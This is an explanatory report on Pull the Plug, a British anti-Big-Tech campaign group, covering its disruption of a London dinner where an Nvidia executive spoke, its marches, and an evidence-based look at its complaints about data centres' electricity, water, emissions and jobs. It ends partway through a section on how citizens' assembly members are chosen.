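# Pull the Plug and the disruption of a London tech dinner in October 2026

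## What happened at the London tech dinner?

Pull the Plug is a British campaign group that opposes the control a few large technology companies have over artificial intelligence. In October 2026 its activists disrupted a London tech dinner at which an executive of the American chip company Nvidia spoke. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* dates the group's founding to the end of 2025. Its main demand, according to Pull The Plug's *About Us*, is that the British government fund citizens' assemblies on AI (groups of people chosen by lot who hear evidence and deliberate) and carry out the assemblies' decisions.

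Very little else about the evening is clear. The exact date, the venue, the host and the executive's name are unknown. So are the number of activists, how they got in, what they said or did inside, how long the interruption lasted, whether they walked out or staff removed them, and whether the police arrested anyone. The content of any reply from the host or Nvidia is also unknown. Pull The Plug's home page, *Let People Control AI*, had no account of the dinner at the start of December 2026, when it was mainly advertising a march through London. The group's TikTok, Instagram, YouTube or Bluesky accounts may have a fuller version, though it would be only the group's side of the story.

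How the activists entered and what they did when someone told them to leave are more important gaps than the venue's name, because whether anyone committed an offence depends a good deal on them. So the dinner is a reasonably good example of a kind of protest, but a poor test case for the law or the public's reaction.

The London disruption is also easy to confuse with a better-documented protest in the same month. *Protest over Nvidia chips in Russian drones interrupts Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that protesters interrupted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a keynote speech in Berlin on 21 October. Greenpeace International's press release, *Greenpeace disrupts NVIDIA’s CEO keynote speech at NVIDIA GTC Conference*, identifies the protesters as activists from Greenpeace Germany, which is a different organisation from Pull the Plug.

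Nvidia designs chips used to train and run AI models. It may seem an odd target, since most people have never knowingly used one of its AI products. The company made its name with graphics processors for video games, which do many simple calculations at the same time, as AI also requires. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's output improves. Most of that work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and the multiplications can run side by side. An ordinary computer processor handles far fewer at once and would take impractically long. Running a finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic. Nvidia also supplies the software that programmers use to write for its chips, which makes it expensive for customers to switch to a rival. Google designs its own AI chips, but New Vision's *Nvidia scandal rocks tech world Web Summit* (2026), a November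 2026 report from the news agency AFP, still described Nvidia as dominating the market for chips used in leading AI systems.

Most of those chips end up in data centres, which are buildings full of computers that train and run AI models and other online services. For a large training run, engineers wire thousands of chips together so that they work on one model at the same time. The building needs a large, steady power supply, and it needs a cooling system because the chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Some cooling systems use a lot of water. According to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, a magazine feature of 29 October 2026, data centres use as much electricity as some entire countries. That comparison is loose because it covers all data centres, including those that have nothing to do with AI, and because countries vary enormously in how much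 power they use. Because of these buildings, an argument about software can become a local one about land, power lines and water.

The same feature gives some idea of the mood in Britain that month. Huck described growing grassroots campaigns against the technology industry, involving scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren, among others. It also reported that Microsoft had offered buyouts to 60,000 employees, more than a quarter of its workforce, and that Barclays had announced 5,000 job cuts while its profits rose. Pull the Plug was therefore campaigning amid wider opposition to the industry, though this does not explain why it chose this dinner.

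Campaigners call this direct action, meaning protest that interferes with the activity it opposes, by interrupting, blocking or occupying, instead of only asking others to act. Pull the Plug had first appeared in public with a milder protest, a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google, which Transformer described as the biggest AI protest yet held in the UK. Marchers in a protest like that ask companies and governments to change course but don't stop the people in the offices from working.

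The dinner protest is a slightly awkward fit for the definition of direct action. Interrupting a speech disrupts an event where people in the industry meet and hear from one another, but it does not stop anyone from selling a chip or training a model, as blocking the gates of a data centre might for a few hours. "Disruptive protest" is a looser and probably better term, covering any protest meant to interrupt an event or daily business, whether or not it breaks the law.

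Pull the Plug's reasons for choosing this dinner are unknown, but a dinner has some likely attractions for activists. It puts senior people in one room, within earshot, and security is likely to be lighter than at a company's headquarters. There may be few journalists present, but activists can film the interruption themselves for publicity.

In an earlier example of this, Fossil Free London, a climate group, interrupted a Republican dinner in Windsor celebrating Donald Trump's second state visit to Britain. According to South West Londoner's *Climate protestor and Republican speak after Trump celebration dinner disrupted*, the group's director, Robin Wells, said the campaigners had dressed smartly to sneak in. Inside, they chanted about oil drilling and unfurled a banner reading "Oily money kills". Videos of the intrusion drew more than four million views across TikTok and Instagram, so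 even allowing for repeat plays, far more people saw the protest than could have fitted in the room. The view count doesn't measure how many of them sympathised with the protesters rather than the diners.

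## Who are Pull the Plug?

Pull the Plug's two founders, according to Transformer, are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Transformer dates the group's founding to late 2025, but January 2026 is also cited. Both dates could be right if the founders began planning before Christmas and started recruiting in the new year, but that is a guess, and the short history on the group's website gives no date. Either way, the group was at most a few months old at its first march, on 28 February 2026, and less than a year old when its activists disrupted the dinner.

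The group's own history doesn't name the founders either. It credits "a small group of ordinary people" who worried about what AI was doing to their industries, communities and environment. That may well describe Atkinson, but it understates the background of Lurken, who had already helped to start one of the best-known protest movements in Britain.

### The debt to Extinction Rebellion

Extinction Rebellion launched in 2018 and became famous for blocking roads and bridges in London to demand faster action on climate change. It shortens its three demands to "Tell the Truth", "Act Now" and "Decide Together". The third means the government should set up a citizens' assembly on the climate and follow its decisions. Pull the Plug asks for much the same thing for AI.

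In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a media volunteer for the climate group who joined the February march wrote that the marchers' message fitted all three of the group's demands: honesty about the risks of AI, safeguards before the systems become too powerful to regulate, and democratic decisions about where the limits should lie. She was describing someone else's campaign in her own movement's terms, so her essay is evidence of sympathy more than of influence. Lurken's role is better evidence of influence, though how the two founders settled on their main demand, a citizens' assembly, is unknown. It was not an obvious choice, since earlier movements on climate and economics had often called for such assemblies and rarely made much progress, as Transformer pointed out.

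Some of the habits are similar too. After the February march, people shared hot vegan food and discussed their fears and hopes in small groups. The volunteer recognised this as her own movement's way of combining protest with care for protesters. Extinction Rebellion supporters marched with Pull the Plug again in December.

Pull the Plug's attitude to the police was different from Extinction Rebellion's, at least at first. In its early years Extinction Rebellion encouraged supporters to risk arrest, and the police arrested more than a thousand of them during its London protests of April 2019. Pull the Plug organised its first march with PauseAI, an international group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more capable AI. In its invitation, PauseAI promised a nonviolent, legal and family-friendly event that the organisers had discussed with the police. The disruption of the dinner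 in October was closer to Extinction Rebellion's early style.

Pull the Plug seems to be connected to Extinction Rebellion through people and ideas. There is no sign that Extinction Rebellion funds or directs it.

### Team, supporters and money

Pull the Plug lists five people on its website, by first name only, each with a portrait drawn in MS Paint. Ioan edits the site, writes opinion pieces and talks to journalists. Zainab plans the national demonstration, prepares training for local campaigners and works with existing campaigns against data centres. Hayley raises money. Lewis runs the website and the servers, and sometimes helps with campaigning in Scotland. Harry looks after the YouTube channel and helps with outreach and "actions". He may be Harry Atkinson, whose film background would suit the job. Lurken is not on the list. It is unclear which of the five, if any, the group pays.

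Hayley says the group's income comes from memberships, foundations and individual contributions. It also takes donations through a crowdfunding page. The group doesn't name the foundations on its team page or give any amounts, so readers can't tell whether most of its money comes from small donations, as the word "grassroots" suggests, or from a few large grants. Many campaigns are equally vague, but Pull the Plug complains that the government listens to industrial lobbyists over its own citizens, so a critic could fairly ask who funds the group's own campaigning.

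The structure below the national team is unclear. A London local group held a meeting on 2 December 2026 to make placards, with food and materials provided. The number of other local groups is unknown. Zainab and Hayley both work on a universities campaign, and Pull The Plug's sign-up form for the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, includes a box for people who want to run an event at their own university. Other boxes include art, film, fundraising, "action planning" and "action taking". A stranger can volunteer for an action in about a minute, but the form has no definition of the term, which could mean stewarding a march or walking into a dinner.

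### Is the group "anti-AI"?

Journalists tend to call the group anti-AI. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) promised readers a look inside the "anti-AI movement", and Transformer wrote that the February march might lay the foundations for a mass anti-AI movement. The group says it is "not against tech, nor are we anti-AI". It says it wants to pull the plug on the undemocratic control that large technology companies have over AI.

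There is a reasonable case for taking this at face value. In PauseAI's (2026) press release on the day of the February march, a Pull the Plug spokesperson granted that AI sometimes does boring tasks for people and helps with everyday admin, but complained that politicians were giving it power over people's lives without asking them. Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, a sympathetic report on the same march, also described the organisers as opposed to unregulated use of AI by governments and corporations, not to AI itself. The group's main demand, for a citizens' assembly, would bind the group as well as the government. If the assembly heard the evidence and voted for more AI in hospitals, Pull the Plug would have to accept it.

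The group's other statements help explain the label. In its call for the December march, the group recalled official promises that AI would bring jobs and growth, said that people had "seen none of that", and listed harms but no benefits. Tom, a speaker from Pull the Plug, called AI "extractive capitalism at its worst", according to Royle (2026) in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, an article in the Socialist Workers Party's newspaper. Lewis mentions with some pride that he built the group's website without using AI. Many marchers went further than the official line. Several whom Transformer interviewed in February thought people used AI mostly for frivolous things and doubted that its benefits would ever outweigh its drawbacks. One musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses.

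So "anti-AI" fairly describes part of the crowd, but it is a poor description of Pull the Plug's demand, which is for a say over AI rather than a ban on it.

### The march of 28 February 2026

The sign-up page for the group's first public event, *March Against The Machines*, billed it as the first AI march in the UK. That claim depends on not counting as a march the protest PauseAI held in London the previous summer, with a few dozen people. PauseAI called this the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI, which excludes events like the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which was far larger but was about several issues besides AI.

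The marchers gathered at noon outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road, near King's Cross station. They then walked to the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, stopping at each for speeches. They briefly stopped traffic on a main road. Outside Meta, the host asked the crowd whether it trusted technology companies to protect jobs, data and children, and the crowd shouted "no" each time.

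The speakers had little in common. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a £1.5 billion case against Apple on behalf of 36 million App Store customers, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, spoke about the electricity that new data centres would need. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, had left the AI industry after twelve years because of the dangers, and Irina Tavera, also of PauseAI, warned about autonomous weapons. Among the supporting groups, Mad Youth Organise wanted a tax on large technology companies to pay for mental health programmes, and Black Sox campaigns for global equity for Africa and the Global South.

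The demands reflected this. PauseAI wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause if everyone else paused too, while Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies. The coalition asked the government for both. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), a trade-press summary from two days later, lists binding assemblies alongside stronger safeguards and a global pause on frontier research.

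Pull the Plug wants a popular movement, and Transformer's reporter found one good sign that the organisers had reached new people. The reporter expected everyone to be talking about that week's big news story, a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, but the protesters who were asked about it hadn't been following it. They were more likely to bring up data centres and water, and a group of picture-book authors and illustrators were worried about AI companies copying their work.

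The day ended with what the organisers called an assembly at St George the Martyr, a church in Bloomsbury. Assemble, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, ran it. Dozens of people discussed their concerns and, according to Real Media, worked out a strategy for building the movement, which Pull the Plug was to promote over the following months. It was not a proper citizens' assembly, because the participants had not been chosen by lot and had all just come from a protest about AI.

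### How many people marched?

Published figures for turnout at the February march vary widely. Real Media put the crowd at around a couple of hundred. Transformer reported an estimated 300 at the peak, and PauseAI announced "more than 300" the same day. Pull the Plug counted 500. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote that she had marched with "thousands" of others.

The attendance figures differ partly because they count different things. Transformer's 300 is the number of people present at the busiest moment, while Pull the Plug's 500 is everyone who turned up at any point in the day, including at the assembly in the church.

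Some arithmetic shows whether those two figures can both be true. The average time that each person stayed equals the total hours that everyone spent at the event, divided by the number of people who came:

average stay = (average number present × length of event) ÷ total number who came

The organisers advertised the event for noon to 4 pm. With at most 300 people present at any time, the crowd spent no more than 300 × 4 = 1,200 hours there in total. If 500 people came, they stayed for at most 2.4 hours each on average. That is quite believable for a march with four stops, where some people join late and others go home before the discussion.

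The volunteer's "thousands" is much less plausible. It means at least 2,000 people, and 1,200 hours shared among 2,000 people is 36 minutes each. Even if the assembly kept the event going until 6 pm, the average would be under an hour. Most people on a march stay with it for a good while, so a turnover that fast is very unlikely. The volunteer could still be right if the peak figure were several times too low, but Real Media's count suggests that it is, if anything, too high. She was writing a personal essay a week later and didn't say how she arrived at the figure, so "thousands" is best read as an impression of a big, lively crowd.

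The figure of 300 is also uncertain. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, explained why in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), a review of the group's work, and in the discussion beneath it. His figures for protests usually reflect the largest number present at once, but people on a march keep moving, and they arrive and leave at different times. This march was also too large for anyone to see everyone at the same moment, so he called the 300 "highly uncertain". He thought it was reasonably conservative because Pull the Plug had estimated 500. That comparison is weaker if the 500 was a total for the day, as Transformer reported, since a day's total should be higher than a peak anyway. The estimates near 300 are also not clearly independent of one another, because reporters often get their numbers from organisers.

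Someone could get a better count fairly easily by standing at a narrow point on the route and counting everyone who passes, or by filming the whole procession from a window and counting later. With a few hundred people this takes minutes. The count misses anyone who joins after that point, but other people can check it.

The same estimate may explain a claim that Pull the Plug has 300 members. The source of this figure is unclear. The group gives no membership number on its home page or in its description of itself, and Transformer didn't report one. Someone could easily have turned 300 marchers into 300 members. If so, the mistake is large, because the march was a joint event. Miller wrote that the two groups were there in equal numbers, which would make Pull the Plug's share about 150. He added that many people had come for both, and that PauseAI had more sign-ups.

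Even a genuine figure would mean little without a definition of who it counts. It might count only active volunteers, or paying members, since Hayley's mention of memberships suggests that some supporters pay. It might also count everyone who has filled in the form on the group's home page, which is open to anyone and asks only for a name, an email address, a postcode and a way to get involved. Miller's numbers for PauseAI UK are a useful comparison because he separated levels of commitment. About 20 volunteers gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. Three hundred names on a mailing list would be unremarkable for a group that had organised a march. If 300 people regularly turned up, Pull the Plug would be doing better than PauseAI UK, the longer-established campaign it marched with.

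### The march of 5 December 2026

Pull the Plug reused the name March Against the Machines for a national demonstration on 5 December, about two months after the dinner. Accounts differ on who organised it. Royle credits Pull the Plug alone. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, names Extinction Rebellion as a joint organiser. *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (Kumar, 2026), a report on a Telugu-language site, mentions both groups only as participants. Pull the Plug had announced that it would lead the march and welcome any organisation with concerns about AI, so it was most likely Pull the Plug's event, with help from Extinction Rebellion.

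In December the route ran from the BBC's headquarters in Portland Place to Downing Street, instead of past the technology companies' offices as it had in February. The change fits Pull the Plug's demands, which are addressed to the government. The February route had suited PauseAI, whose demand was addressed to chief executives, and none of the reports name PauseAI as an organiser in December.

The marchers' demands had also become broader. In February, Pull the Plug had used its sign-up page to ask for binding citizens' assemblies. The December call was for "greater democratic oversight and regulation" and didn't mention binding assemblies. The group hadn't dropped the idea, since it scheduled a discussion for straight after the march about the results of what it described as the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI. But regulation is easier for trade unionists and climate campaigners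 to march for, and the group was plainly trying to attract both, inviting people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs. Its list of grievances had grown too, and now covered misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work, pressure on public services, and harm that it said fell hardest on women, trans people and racialised people.

The crowd brought giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The most interesting contingent was probably the 35 people who came by coach from north Devon, where they are fighting a plan by the company XLinks for a large data centre and battery store near Great Torrington. The rally's speakers included a member of Nijjor Manush, a group opposing a data centre on the site of the old Truman Brewery in east London, and a student worried about graduating into a weak job market. Duncan McCann, head of technology at the Good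 Law Project, a legal campaign group, also took part. Local objectors like those from Devon are fighting over a specific planning decision, which they can win or lose whatever happens to national AI policy. Pull the Plug can bring them national attention, and they give the group, which is young and centred on London, some support in places where it has little.

Royle and Mills both wrote that hundreds of people turned out, and Kumar called it a huge protest, but none of them gave an exact number. "Hundreds" could mean anything from fewer people than in February to two or three times as many, so it is unclear whether the group's following had grown over the year. Mills wrote that PauseAI had drawn around 1,000 people to its own rally two weeks earlier.

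Mills is also the only source on the policing, and a fairly weak one. According to the article, the Metropolitan Police watched the march without interfering and had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon. The organisers had advertised the march as lasting until about 4 pm, so the arrest report doesn't cover the end of the day, when the crowd was at or near Downing Street.

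## Why target Nvidia, and are the complaints about data centres right?

Nvidia is a sensible target for a group that objects to a few companies controlling AI, because most of the big AI developers buy its chips. Estimates from 2024 and 2025 commonly put its share of the AI chip market at 80% or more. These estimates usually leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, so Nvidia's share of all AI computing is lower. Still, no other company supplies so many competing AI developers.

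In September 2025 Nvidia said it would invest £2 billion in British AI start-ups, and that it and its partners would spend up to £11 billion on data centres in Britain equipped with its chips. According to *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), an issue of an infrastructure newsletter, the government put that month's pledges from American technology firms at £31 billion, including $30 billion over four years from Microsoft. These sums probably overlap, since Microsoft's data centres need chips too.

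All of these were commitments, and "up to £11 billion" is a maximum. It is unclear how much the companies have spent. Anthony at GridteamAI looked in American firms' own documents for the British share of their capital spending and found none that split it by country. Stan (2026) reported in *London Tech Week 2026* that the government has also promised a £1.1 billion AI hardware plan and £400 million for buying specialist AI chips. Some of that money may go to Nvidia's competitors, including AMD, which pledged £2 billion to Britain the same week.

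Nvidia has access to ministers. Jensen Huang hosted a reception at King's Cross on 18 September 2025, and Nvidia lists among the guests Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and the secretaries of state for technology and for business. The guest list is evidence of access, but not of influence over any decision. Pull the Plug's point is roughly that few campaign groups could get the same three people into a room.

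The complaints about data centres apply less well to Nvidia, which doesn't choose where most of the buildings go or how operators cool them. Pull The Plug blames AI for "massive damage to the environment" and objects to the rapid expansion of data centres, and Computer Weekly named it among the groups in a day of action against them. The group's call for the December march contained no figures, so testing the complaints requires figures from other sources.

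### Electricity and the grid queue

Engineers describe a data centre by the most power it can draw at any moment, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). They measure the energy a whole industry uses over a year in terawatt-hours (TWh). One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on a household electricity bill.

Data centres took about 4.5 TWh from Britain's grid in 2024, which was 2% of the total and 41% more than in 2020, according to the ONS, the national statistics office. The count is somewhat low because it leaves out data centres that organisations run for their own use, as Shah (2026) explained in *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain*. Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026) put the share at 2.5% in *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs, using a figure from a House of Lords debate in January 2025.

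*UK data centres now consume 5.9% of national electricity* (2026), a blog post by the energy supplier Fuse Energy, gives a much higher estimate, which is hard to reconcile with the capacity of the country's data centres. A 5.9% share would be nearly 15 TWh, and Britain's roughly 2 GW of data centres would use only 17.5 TWh if they all ran at full power all year. They almost certainly don't, since NESO, the public body that operates the electricity system, told MPs that demand at a new site takes an average of seven years to build up. A share between 2% and 3% is more believable.

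So data centres are a small part of demand today, and the complaint is much stronger when it is about growth. NESO's September 2026 forecast, which Anthony at GridteamAI reproduced, has their annual use rising from 5.4 TWh in 2026 to 14.6 TWh in 2031 and 23.5 TWh in 2036. The 2031 and 2036 figures equal about 6% and 9% of the electricity Britain took from the grid in 2024. The real shares should be lower, since electric cars and heating will also push up total demand. NESO's previous forecast was higher, at just over 20 TWh by 2030, though NESO had told MPs that better information on how hard data centres run might reduce the figure.

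Campaigners and developers both cite a far bigger number, the queue for grid connections. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator, reports that the queue of large electricity users grew from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025. Data centres account for about 73 GW of it, in around 315 projects. Britain's peak demand is 45 GW, so these data centres could together draw more power than the whole country does at its peak if they were all built.

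Most of the data centres in the queue for a grid connection will probably never be built. A place in the queue is cheap and raises the value of the land, so developers apply before they have a customer, the money or planning permission. NESO expects only 8.7 GW of data centres to be connected by 2036, so treating 73 GW as future demand overstates it several times over.

But a speculative queue also ties up capacity that other projects could use and misleads network companies about where to build. Ofgem has proposed that data centres above 40 MW provide a returnable commitment of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt requested. A 500 MW project would have to guarantee between £119 million and £356 million, which it would lose if it dropped out. Developers would also have to show at set stages that they had a credible customer and had ordered the electrical equipment.

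The government wants faster growth than NESO expects. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) estimates that Britain needs 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030, three times the current capacity of all the country's data centres.

### One large site compared with households

The government has designated five AI Growth Zones, areas meant to support data centres of more than 500 MW, with quicker grid connections and cheaper power. A 500 MW site would have about 40 times the capacity of the average British data centre in 2025, which was 12 MW.

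A data centre's annual use depends on its load, meaning the average share of its maximum power that it really draws:

annual use = maximum power × hours in a year × load

*Data Centres' Dilution Dividend*, Boswall's essay on electricity bills, assumes loads of 80% to 95%. At 80%, the 500 MW site uses about 3.5 TWh a year (500 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8). That is as much as about 1.03 million households use, at Boswall's average of 3,400 kWh each.

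The result depends heavily on the load. Britain had about 1.6 GW of data centres in 2024, according to an earlier House of Commons Library briefing. If those used 4.5 TWh, they averaged only 32% of their maximum, though this is probably a bit low because the 4.5 TWh leaves out some sites that the 1.6 GW may include. At 32%, the same site would use 1.4 TWh, as much as roughly 410,000 households. A new site could easily start near the lower figure and move towards the higher one as customers fill it.

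Household comparisons also make almost any industrial site sound alarming. At the higher load, this one would add about 1.4% to the electricity Britain took from the grid in 2024. That is a lot for one site, and more than three-quarters of what all the country's data centres used that year, but it wouldn't overwhelm the national system. The local network is more of a problem, because somebody has to build lines and substations to the site.

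### Would data centres raise bills?

Data centres could raise or lower other customers' electricity bills, depending on who pays for the new equipment. Much of a bill covers fixed costs, such as those of pylons and cables, which stay about the same however much electricity people use. Energy UK's *Response to Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres* (2026), a submission from the industry's trade body, argued that new users would share those costs and so reduce everyone else's share.

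As a hypothetical example, suppose fixed costs are £10 billion a year and customers use 250 TWh, so they pay £40 per megawatt-hour towards those costs. If data centres add 25 TWh and need no new equipment, the charge falls to about £36. If the network companies have to spend an extra £1 billion a year to connect them, and recover it from everyone equally, the charge returns to £40. If connecting them costs more than that, households pay more than before.

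Boswall estimated that an average household would save £16 to £20 a year through lower charges for the network and for balancing supply with demand. The estimate doesn't include any rise in the wholesale price of electricity, which extra demand could cause by making expensive gas plants run more often. The saving is plausible but small, and a modest error in the assumptions would cancel it.

A data centre's effect on the grid depends heavily on its location. Scotland often has more wind power than the lines to England can carry, so NESO pays wind farms there to turn down and gas plants further south to turn up. A data centre in Scotland could use some of that wind. NESO's *Growing energy demand in Scotland could help lower long term bills* (2026) made this case, but NESO told MPs that it expected at most 20% of future data centre demand to go to Scotland, even with strong incentives. Most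 existing sites are around London and the South East, where they add to the pressure on the network.

To encourage the move, the government offers discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland and £14 in the North East from April 2027, if Parliament passes the legislation. For the 500 MW site at 80% load, the Scottish discount would be worth up to £84 million a year. That may be good value if the site saves the system as much in payments to wind farms. If it doesn't, other customers or taxpayers cover the difference, which is awkward for a government that also says data centres must pay their fair share.

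The complaint that households will pay for AI's electricity is therefore unproven, as is the opposite claim. Campaigners are right to demand that developers pay for the connections they need, which is also the stated position of Ofgem and the government.

### Emissions

The campaigners' complaint about emissions is better supported. Imperial College London's *Evidence submission to the inquiry into risks and opportunities* (2026) concluded that energy use and emissions would probably rise in the near term even if efficiency improved greatly, because demand for AI is growing so quickly.

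The usual reply is that data centres can pay for new clean power. Operators sign long contracts to buy power from wind or solar farms, which can help developers borrow the money to build them. A contract cuts emissions only if the farm would not have been built otherwise, and the data centre still needs other power on windless nights. Clark and colleagues noted that some studies doubt whether these contracts reduce emissions. Energy UK itself said that growth in data centres could bring more low-carbon generation "with policy change", for example to the rules on how companies report their emissions.

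Some developers are turning to gas. Anthony at GridteamAI (2026) reported in *Pipe dream* that seven British data centre connections had secured gas supplies. The power from that gas could equal a third or more of all the gas power in one official scenario for 2030. Government policy lets "exceptionally strategic" data centres generate their own power, including with gas turbines, while they wait for the grid. A gas plant emits very roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the 500 MW site would emit about 1.4 million tonnes in a year of running on gas. According to Alexander (2026) in *'Completely lacking in teeth'*, Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which coordinates Scottish campaigns against data centres, called the covenant "completely lacking in teeth".

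The covenant sets an efficiency target for new sites, a "power usage effectiveness" of 1.3 or better. This means that cooling and other equipment use no more than 30 MW for every 100 MW that reaches the computers. The target limits waste in the building, but not the number of computers. An operator that doubles the size of its site can still meet it while using twice as much electricity.

### Greenpeace's study of Nvidia

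Nvidia is more directly responsible for the emissions from making its chips. "Nvidia's Green Illusion", an analysis Greenpeace East Asia published in March 2026, concluded that the company's supply chain emissions had more than doubled in three years. Greenpeace (2026) reported this finding when it announced a protest at an Nvidia conference in San Jose. Most of Nvidia's manufacturing is in countries such as Taiwan and South Korea, whose grids still depend heavily on fossil fuels. Greenpeace wants Nvidia to invest in wind and solar there and to publish its suppliers' electricity use and emissions every year.

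The announcement doesn't explain the method or include a reply from Nvidia. The method matters because companies rarely measure supply chain emissions directly. They often multiply what they spend with each supplier by an average figure for emissions per dollar, so a price rise can increase the estimate even if emissions haven't risen. A study that used suppliers' own electricity data would be much stronger evidence.

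Nvidia's sales also grew, from about $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $130 billion two years later, so emissions per dollar of sales have almost certainly fallen despite the doubling. Nvidia could fairly point to that, and it often argues that each generation of its chips does more computing for the same electricity. Neither point really answers Greenpeace, whose complaint is about total emissions, and the second concerns running the chips, not making them. The finding is credible, but it concerns factories in Asia and is little help in judging whether a data centre in Devon or Northumberland is a bad idea.

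### Water

The complaint that British data centres are secretive about their water use is correct. Operators don't have to record how much they use, as Global Government Forum's *Data centres threaten UK's ability to meet climate targets, fear MPs* reported, and most don't share what they know, according to the BBC's *Data centres to be expanded across UK as concerns mount*. Nobody has a reliable total, so nobody can properly confirm or dismiss the complaint that they use too much.

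Physics at least gives a range for how much water a site could use. Some cooling systems evaporate water, which removes about one kilowatt-hour of heat for every 1.5 litres. The 500 MW site at 80% load gives off 400 MW of heat, or 9.6 million kilowatt-hours a day. Removing all of it by evaporation would take about 14 million litres a day, roughly what 100,000 people use at home. A closed-loop system recirculates the same water and releases the heat to the air through radiators, so it uses very little after the first fill. Real sites fall between these extremes, and in Britain's climate cold air can provide much of the cooling for most of the year. In a 2025 survey by the trade body techUK, about half of the English sites that responded used cooling systems without water.

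However, saving water usually takes more electricity. IET's *Government must track data centre water usage to meet sustainability goals* pointed out that evaporation is more energy-efficient than air conditioning. An operator that installs closed-loop cooling in response to complaints about water may therefore make the electricity problem slightly worse. The covenant encourages closed loops and asks "strategic" data centres to report their water use every year, but other operators can continue to publish nothing.

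Even the 14 million litres is only about 0.1% of England's public water supply. But water companies can't cheaply move large amounts of water across the country, so a site that takes as much as a small city has to get it from local reservoirs and rivers. According to *Water use in data centre and AI appendix 2*, a paper on the government's website, the demand is often in regions already under serious water stress, and water companies' long-term plans don't track it. Shortages have already stopped some housebuilding. Water use is therefore a weak objection to AI in general, but it can be a very good objection to a particular data centre.

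### Jobs, growth and control

The figures mostly support Pull the Plug's complaint about broken promises of jobs, at least permanent local jobs. A planned £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland, with up to ten data centres, should create 400 full-time jobs on the site. That is £25 million per job, according to *Data centres*, a campaign page from the environmental charity Global Action Plan.

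That figure is correct but a little unfair. The £10 billion is private money, and much of the cost of an AI data centre goes on chips and electrical equipment, which nobody would expect to create jobs in Northumberland. When the government announced the project in 2024, it promised 4,000 jobs, including 1,200 in construction. The construction jobs last only until the building is finished, and most of the rest must be jobs that the government expects to appear elsewhere in the economy, which are much harder to check.

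The same problem affects the national totals. POST's *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, a note from Parliament's science office, gives £28.2 billion of planned investment and 15,000 expected jobs for the AI Growth Zones. That is one job for every £1.9 million, about thirteen times as many jobs per pound as the permanent posts at Blyth. The 15,000 probably includes builders and suppliers, though the zones could instead be far more labour-intensive. techUK estimates that data centres add £4.7 billion a year to the economy, but it averaged international studies to get this figure because Britain's statistics have no separate category for the industry.

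The government's better argument is that the health service, defence and other essential services shouldn't depend entirely on computers overseas, which another country could cut off in a crisis or when chips are scarce. This worry is reasonable, and it would justify some domestic capacity even if the data centres employed nobody. It doesn't obviously justify 6 GW, since many of the new data centres would serve ordinary commercial customers. Britain would also still rely on American companies for the chips, and those companies would often own the buildings too. Under the covenant, developers are asked to support British AI hardware, which would help eventually, but for now British data centres that run on Nvidia's chips only partly solve the problem.

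High electricity prices may slow the building of data centres more than protesters do. Very large business users in the UK paid 21.76p per unit of electricity in late 2025. That was the highest price among the 14 countries in an official table that Anthony at GridteamAI cited, and about twice the median.

Ministers have meanwhile made planning permission easier to get. English councils must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and developers can choose to have a minister decide their application instead of the council. Objectors can still win in court. In one case the government conceded that a planning permission should be quashed after campaigners argued that ministers had not properly considered the site's electricity demand. When Lidstone's petition, *Ban the construction of new AI data centres*, passed 10,000 signatures, the government replied that it had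 no plans for a ban and would leave the effects on each community to individual planning decisions. Its draft policy for deciding the largest applications is open for public comment until 8 January 2027.

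## Could a citizens' assembly make binding decisions about AI?

Pull the Plug wants the government to "fund binding Citizens' Assemblies on AI and implement their decisions". It describes the assemblies as "juries of ordinary people, informed by experts", and says it will set one up itself if ministers prefer to listen to lobbyists. Transformer reported a slightly stronger demand, for legally binding assemblies that would decide how AI should be developed. In its short statement of the demand, the group doesn't say how many assemblies there should be, which questions they should answer, or what should happen if a decision needs a new law and MPs vote against it.

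The idea attracted very little support before Pull the Plug existed. *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, a petition listed on Parallel Parliament, asked for an assembly on AI and would have required the government to enact every recommendation. It closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures. Petitions mostly fail because nobody publicises them, so the low count is better evidence that no one was campaigning for an assembly than that the public disliked the idea.

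### How organisers choose the members

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lot, a method called sortition, usually with quotas for age, sex, region and similar traits. They normally post invitations to addresses picked at random, then hold a second draw among the people who reply, using a computer program that fills the quotas. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, sent 30,000 letters and got about 1,750 replies for 110 places. Both draws were random, but people chose whether to reply, and about 94% of households didn't.

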